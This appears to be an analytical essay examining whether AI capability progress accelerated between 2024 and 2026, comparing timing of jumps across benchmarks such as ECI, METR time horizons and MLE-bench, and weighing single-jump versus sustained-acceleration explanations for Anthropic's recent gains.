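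People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting them, not from AI doing research autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also saw some evidence that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months. If that increase lasts, it would be better evidence of a feedback loop than the doubling, which could also come from a large, one-time improvement in how people and AI work together.

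## Do the jumps in different measures fall at the same time?

A sudden rise in one measure can come from a better scaffold, a corrected answer key or a lucky run. A large jump in agents' competence should raise several independent measures at about the same time. Four periods are worth checking. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In early 2025, agents that run their own code became part of engineers' daily work. In November and December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new leading models within about three weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

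In the table, "moved" means a measure jumped above its earlier trend or began to rise faster. "Did not move" means it stayed close to that trend, which may already have been steep.

| Measure | Reasoning models, September 2024 | Code-running agents, early 2025 | New models, November–December 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, all developers | moved | did not move | did not move | did not move |
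| AECI, Anthropic only | did not move | did not move | disputed | moved |
| METR's 50% time horizon | moved | unclear | did not move | no usable data |
| WeirdML | did not move | did not move | did not move | no data |
| MLE-bench record | moved | unclear | moved, mostly through scaffolds | no data |
| Training-code speedup | no data | no data | moved | did not move |
| Anthropic's compiler task | no data | no data | moved | did not move |
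| CORE-Bench, same scaffold | no data | no data | moved, on weak evidence | saturated |
| PostTrainBench | no data | no data | moved for Anthropic's agents only | no data |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer | did not move | moved | moved | unclear |

Most tests of machine-learning work began in late 2024 or later, so evidence about the first two dates comes mainly from general measures of capability.

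Some jumps will also coincide by chance. Suppose eight measures each show one false jump, in a random two-month period within two years. There is about a 27% chance that at least three will fall in the same period. Three matching entries in a column are therefore weak evidence unless there is also a plausible cause.

### The 2024 break

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record when they came out, and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break:

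score = a + b × time + c × max(0, time − break)

Epoch AI modelled the score as rising at one constant rate before a break and another after it. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two criteria that penalize extra parameters. The criteria favoured two lines by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact size or date of the speedup. Epoch AI didn't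 compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, which would have no break.

The interval for the break's date ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. But forcing the lines to meet can place a break too early. Suppose scores rose by 8.3 points a year until September, then jumped by 3 points and rose by 15.5 a year after that. If we extend the later line backwards, it meets the earlier one in April. In an analysis published in April 2026, Epoch AI allowed for a jump as well as a new slope, and found both. Still, reasoning models may not explain the whole break, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, already scored four points higher than GPT-4o in May 2024.

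The AI Impacts method measures the jump in months of progress at the old rate. The record rose by 10 points in the 6.8 months from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the full o1 in December. That rise would have taken 14.3 months at the old rate, so o1 was about seven and a half months ahead of the trend. At the later rate of 15.5 points a year, it was less than one month ahead.

Around the same time, developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began to write out their reasoning before answering, and each answer used more computing power. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. Pretraining probably contributed little at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the company's own chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that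 the chart's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

The measures closest to machine-learning engineering give different results for this date. With the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview won almost twice as many MLE-bench medals as GPT-4o. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. But much of that growth lies below 30 minutes, where *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found the scale least reliable. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 39 minutes for o1.

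WeirdML, which tests models on writing programs for unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

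A change of slope can also turn into a level jump if the faster growth ends. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which the horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years, then returns to doubling every seven. The horizon would end up about ten times as long as it would have been without the fast period, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. By 2030, what had looked like an acceleration at the time might look like one large step.

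### Agents that run their own code

Anthropic's engineers began merging more code in 2025, the year Claude Code appeared, but general capability didn't jump at the same time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, scored 141.6 on ECI, slightly below the 142.3 that o1 had reached the previous December.

This step may not appear in benchmark scores because researchers had been letting models run code in tests since at least 2023, when MLAgentBench tested GPT-4. METR and OpenAI also allowed it, so the scores already included the benefit of running code before most engineers had a convenient way to use it. The change in early 2025 was mainly in products, so it is better described as crossing a threshold than as a jump in competence. The threshold didn't matter equally for everyone, since experienced developers in METR's trial that spring worked more slowly when they could use AI.

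METR's time horizon doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and o3 in April, which put o3 a little over two months ahead of a trend of one doubling every four months. However, the two models' confidence intervals overlap, and Opus 4, released a month later, had a shorter horizon than o3. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 could run code in METR's tests, so that ability can't explain the difference.

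### The models of late 2025

The last two months of 2025 have the most "moved" entries in the table, but four of the six compare Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5. Because those four come from different tests, a fault in one test is less likely to explain the whole rise. But they cover only one company's models, so they can't show that agents in general improved abruptly.

Those two models also belong to different product lines, so Opus 4.1, from August, is a fairer comparison for Opus 4.5. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the speedup on the training-code test rose from 2.5× to 16.5×, which is a larger rise but over a longer period of just under four months.

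The MLE-bench record rose quickly too, but two of the autumn's largest gains came from scaffolds running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. ECI was on trend, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring four points more than GPT-5 had in August, close to the 4.4 expected at 15.5 points a year.

The apparent jump in METR's horizon with Opus 4.5 depends on the success rate and the set of tasks used. In Epoch AI's data for the original tasks, the 50% horizon is 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 289 for Opus 4.5, which came out five days later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. On METR's revised tasks, the 50% horizon grew more slowly than a doubling every four months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

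The larger rise came with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which isn't one of the four dates. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling that measurement "extremely noisy".

It is unclear what changed technically in late 2025. thezvi dates OpenAI's renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3, which came after these models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced its gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. On this view, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The leading score across the industry sped up only in 2024 and kept roughly the same pace afterwards.

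Epoch AI's scores mostly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year both before and after February 2024, so it doesn't show the 2024 break. It rose six points from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, a rate of 20 points a year, but each score is uncertain by about three points either way. OpenAI's best score rose by 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by almost 22 in the 15 months to GPT-5. The rate much more than doubled, partly because the comparison starts with GPT-4, which topped the index for about a year.

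Combining companies' figures can produce an acceleration even when no company has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

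### Was Mythos Preview a single jump?

In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its earlier leading models, which had gained 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line:

5.8 / 13.6 × 12 = 5.1 months

Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within its margin of error. The main evidence for a single jump is that one model was about five months ahead of the old trend and the next public model was back on it.

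The size of the jump depends on which model the calculation starts from. Anthropic had also estimated the growth rate from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at 67.4 points a year, 4.3 times the earlier rate. The gain over the two months between those models would have taken 8.6 months at the earlier rate, a jump of 6.6 months after subtracting the two that passed. When Anthropic started the fit at Opus 4.5 instead, the rate was 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier one, so Mythos Preview's score can also look like part of a steadier acceleration rather than a sudden leap.

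Other measures don't show a jump of this size. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the training-code speedup rose slightly less than its earlier trend predicts. METR had too few long tasks to measure Mythos Preview's time horizon.

The opposing view is that Anthropic's progress sped up and stayed faster. As thezvi concedes, the public models alone could also fit a single jump, so this view depends on the unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace includes those models.

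dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the data well. When the faster growth began ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to make use of the new model, the figure was 1.69. These are informal fits to a few uncertain scores, but they show that the jump and the acceleration could both be real.

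They also weaken the argument from Opus 4.7. Mythos is a more capable product line than Opus, so a later Opus model could fall back to the old trend without any slowdown at the frontier. In dprkay's chart, the newer Opus models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. Anthropic may have used Mythos to train them, in which case some of that growth is catch-up and should fade. Two of the unreleased versions, Model 2 and an early Model 3, add little to the case for acceleration because they were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the faster rate.

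The views predict different scores as time passes. For illustration, suppose the old rate was 15 points a year and Mythos Preview was 6 points above the old line. The table gives the expected lead over that line in AECI points:

| Date | Single jump | Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
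| April 2027 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| October 2027 | 6 | 20 | 27 |

In April 2026, the three predictions were within a point of one another, so the data available then could hardly have settled the dispute. If there was only a single jump, Anthropic's best model would score at least nine points lower by April 2027 than on either of the faster paths. It would take longer to tell the two faster paths apart, because single scores can be off by several points.

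Public scores for Model 4 and its successors would be the most useful evidence, because outsiders could include them in ECI without relying on Anthropic's private data. The comparison should use each new leading model, rather than compare an Opus model with a Mythos one. Time horizons from a suite with enough tasks lasting weeks would be a separate check, and Kinniment and colleagues have begun to test models on longer tasks. Anthropic's promised analysis could also help if it includes the scores and training compute behind the trend.

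Confirming that Anthropic's faster growth has lasted wouldn't establish its cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has continued. But OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much with research, and stayed faster for more than a year. A better training method can evidently keep producing gains for some time. One of the Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

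Results from other companies could help distinguish between the two explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up again at developers with similarly capable agents. If Anthropic only benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, OpenAI's progress would not necessarily speed up again.

### When steady gains look abrupt

Use of a model can change much more suddenly than its scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's AECI score was only about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic had given partners early access to the model to find and fix vulnerabilities, so some of the spike came from many organizations starting to look at the same time.

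The rise in the share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI, from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, could also come from steady improvement. As an illustration, suppose that the difficulty of the company's tasks follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that Claude can lead every task below a certain level of difficulty. At 1%, that level is 2.33 standard deviations below the average task. At 26%, it is 0.64 below. Claude's ability has therefore risen by about 1.7 standard deviations in six months. If it rises by the same amount every two months, the share changes like this:

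| | Feb 2026 | Apr | Jun | Aug | Oct | Dec | Feb 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest task Claude can lead, in standard deviations from average | −2.33 | −1.77 | −1.20 | −0.64 | −0.08 | +0.48 | +1.04 |
| Share of tasks led by Claude | 1% | 4% | 11% | 26% | 47% | 68% | 85% |

Another gain of the same size over the next six months would raise the share from 26% to 85%. In the six months before February, the same gain would have raised it from about 0.003% to 1%, which hardly anyone at the company would have noticed.

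Only the February and August shares are Anthropic's estimates, and the rest follow from the assumed bell curve. If many of the remaining tasks are much harder than the curve implies, the share will level off sooner. In Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which thezvi quotes, growth is slower than in this example, and Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.
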